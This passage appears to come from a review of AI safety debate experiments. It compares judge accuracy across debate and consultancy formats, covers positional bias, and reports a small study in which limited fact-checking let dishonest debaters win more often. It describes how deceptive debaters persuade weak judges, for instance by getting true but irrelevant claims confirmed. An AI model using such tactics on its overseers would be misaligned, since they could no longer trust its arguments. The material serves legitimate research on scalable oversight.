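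Khan and colleagues infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as a debate continues, perhaps because the honest one keeps missing the best quotes. However, the model they used to select the most persuasive arguments gave lower scores to arguments for the wrong answer in later rounds, which suggests the opposite. That model compared each argument with a stock reply from the opponent, so its scores don't show what happens when a real opponent answers.

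Consultancy accuracy did rise overall with more rounds, as both honest and dishonest advisers became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the adviser. A comparison after one round would therefore favour debate more than a comparison after six.

### Other settings

Kenton and colleagues varied several settings one at a time and found that most made little difference to judge accuracy:

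| Change to the set-up | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One round instead of three | No significant change |
| One sample per argument instead of the best of four | No substantial fall |
| Debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously | No significant change |
| Judge sees six worked examples | No significant improvement |
| Judge reasons in writing before answering | Lower, or no significant change |

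Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise the debaters' Elo ratings without significantly raising accuracy. Kenton and colleagues see this as a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N sampling is a substitute for training debaters to win. They draw the same conclusion from the extra rounds, though trained debaters might learn to use them better.

Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on tasks with a text hidden from the judge. On text-only tasks with no hidden text, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. The judge can use its own knowledge on these tasks, so the quality of the arguments may matter less.

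Written reasoning didn't help judges, which is surprising because it usually helps models solve problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons for itself may disregard better reasoning from the debaters. Worked examples didn't help their judges, but on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by six points with two to four examples from debates between people. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as they added examples. A setting that makes no difference for one judge and set of tasks may therefore still matter for others.

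The order of the answers can have a large effect on a judge's measured accuracy if experimenters don't control for it. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected. Suppose a judge recognises the right answer in 60% of debates and otherwise picks whichever answer comes first. It scores 100% if the right answer always comes first, but 80% if the order is random.

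Khan and colleagues addressed positional bias by having model judges assess each debate with the answers in both orders. This was necessary because their unswapped transcripts always listed the correct answer first, as Kenton and colleagues learned from Khan's team. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order instead and found that using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. Randomising is therefore enough, and it requires half as many judgements. A fixed order would also distort comparisons between protocols, because the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study often showed more positional bias in debate than in other protocols.

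### How much do rebuttals add?

In the original theory, debate works because each side can expose the other's errors. In their QuALITY experiment, Arnesen and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, read separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
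| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| Debate | A case for each answer, with a chance to reply in the second speech | 77% |

Averaging the judge's probabilities after each case helps a judge who trusts advisers too readily. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in the right answer after reading the case for it, and 70% confident in the wrong answer after reading the opposing case. In single consultancy, this judge accepts either case and is right half of the time. The average probability for the right answer is (90 + 30)/2, or 60%, so the ensembled verdict is correct. It will be correct whenever the honest case is more convincing than the dishonest one.

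Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, although neither adviser sees the other's case. Rebuttals may not explain the remaining two points either. Unlike the advisers, the debaters had trained against an opponent, so they may have learned to use better evidence. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judges were just as accurate in debates with a single turn, where nobody could reply. With 433 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points if the questions are the unit of analysis, so a two-point difference could be due to chance.

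This result may be due to the debaters rather than to rebuttal itself. Arnesen and colleagues can't tell whether their small models failed to engage with each other's arguments or whether the judge gained nothing from reading the replies. QuALITY also suits a side-by-side comparison, because a judge can often see which answer has the better quotes. In a long scientific argument, a judge may not notice an error until someone points it out. Elasky and colleagues found on code and logic problems that one critique, written in response to the proposed solution, gave most of the benefit of a full debate. A first response can therefore be useful even if a longer exchange adds little.

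### When limited fact-checking hurts the judge

Verified quotes help judges, but a judge who can check only a few claims may do worse than one who checks none. The evidence comes from a small 2026 experiment that one person ran independently and posted online. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds, and the experimenter generated 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both see the description, debated for three rounds. The judge couldn't see it, but could ask a fact-checker, another copy of Llama, whether the description supported a particular claim. The fact-checker could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

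The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure comes from 318 debates, three per question.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

The experimenter read the debates in which a judge had been right without fact-checks and wrong with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these failures began when the fact-checker rejected a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker replied "no" instead of "not addressed".

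About 80% of the smaller judge's failures had a different cause. The judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater more. This is weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest debaters also say many true things. If the text supports 95% of the honest side's claims and 85% of the dishonest side's, one confirmed claim should raise a judge's confidence that the debater is honest only from 50% to about 53%.

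With two checks, the larger judge's errors rose from 6 debates to 30, an increase too large to plausibly be chance. The smaller judge's results are less certain, especially because each question appears three times. The larger judge had almost no room to improve, since it was right in 98% of debates without checks. That is far above the accuracy of model judges on QuALITY, and no judge was tested without a debate to see whether the questions were easy to guess. In the published example, only the right answer includes precise figures. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no errors, but that test covered only 39 debates.

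The result is compatible with the benefit of verified quotes on QuALITY, where software compared every marked quotation with the story, so the judge didn't have to decide what to check. In this experiment, the judge chose a few claims from a long exchange, and the model that checked them sometimes made mistakes.
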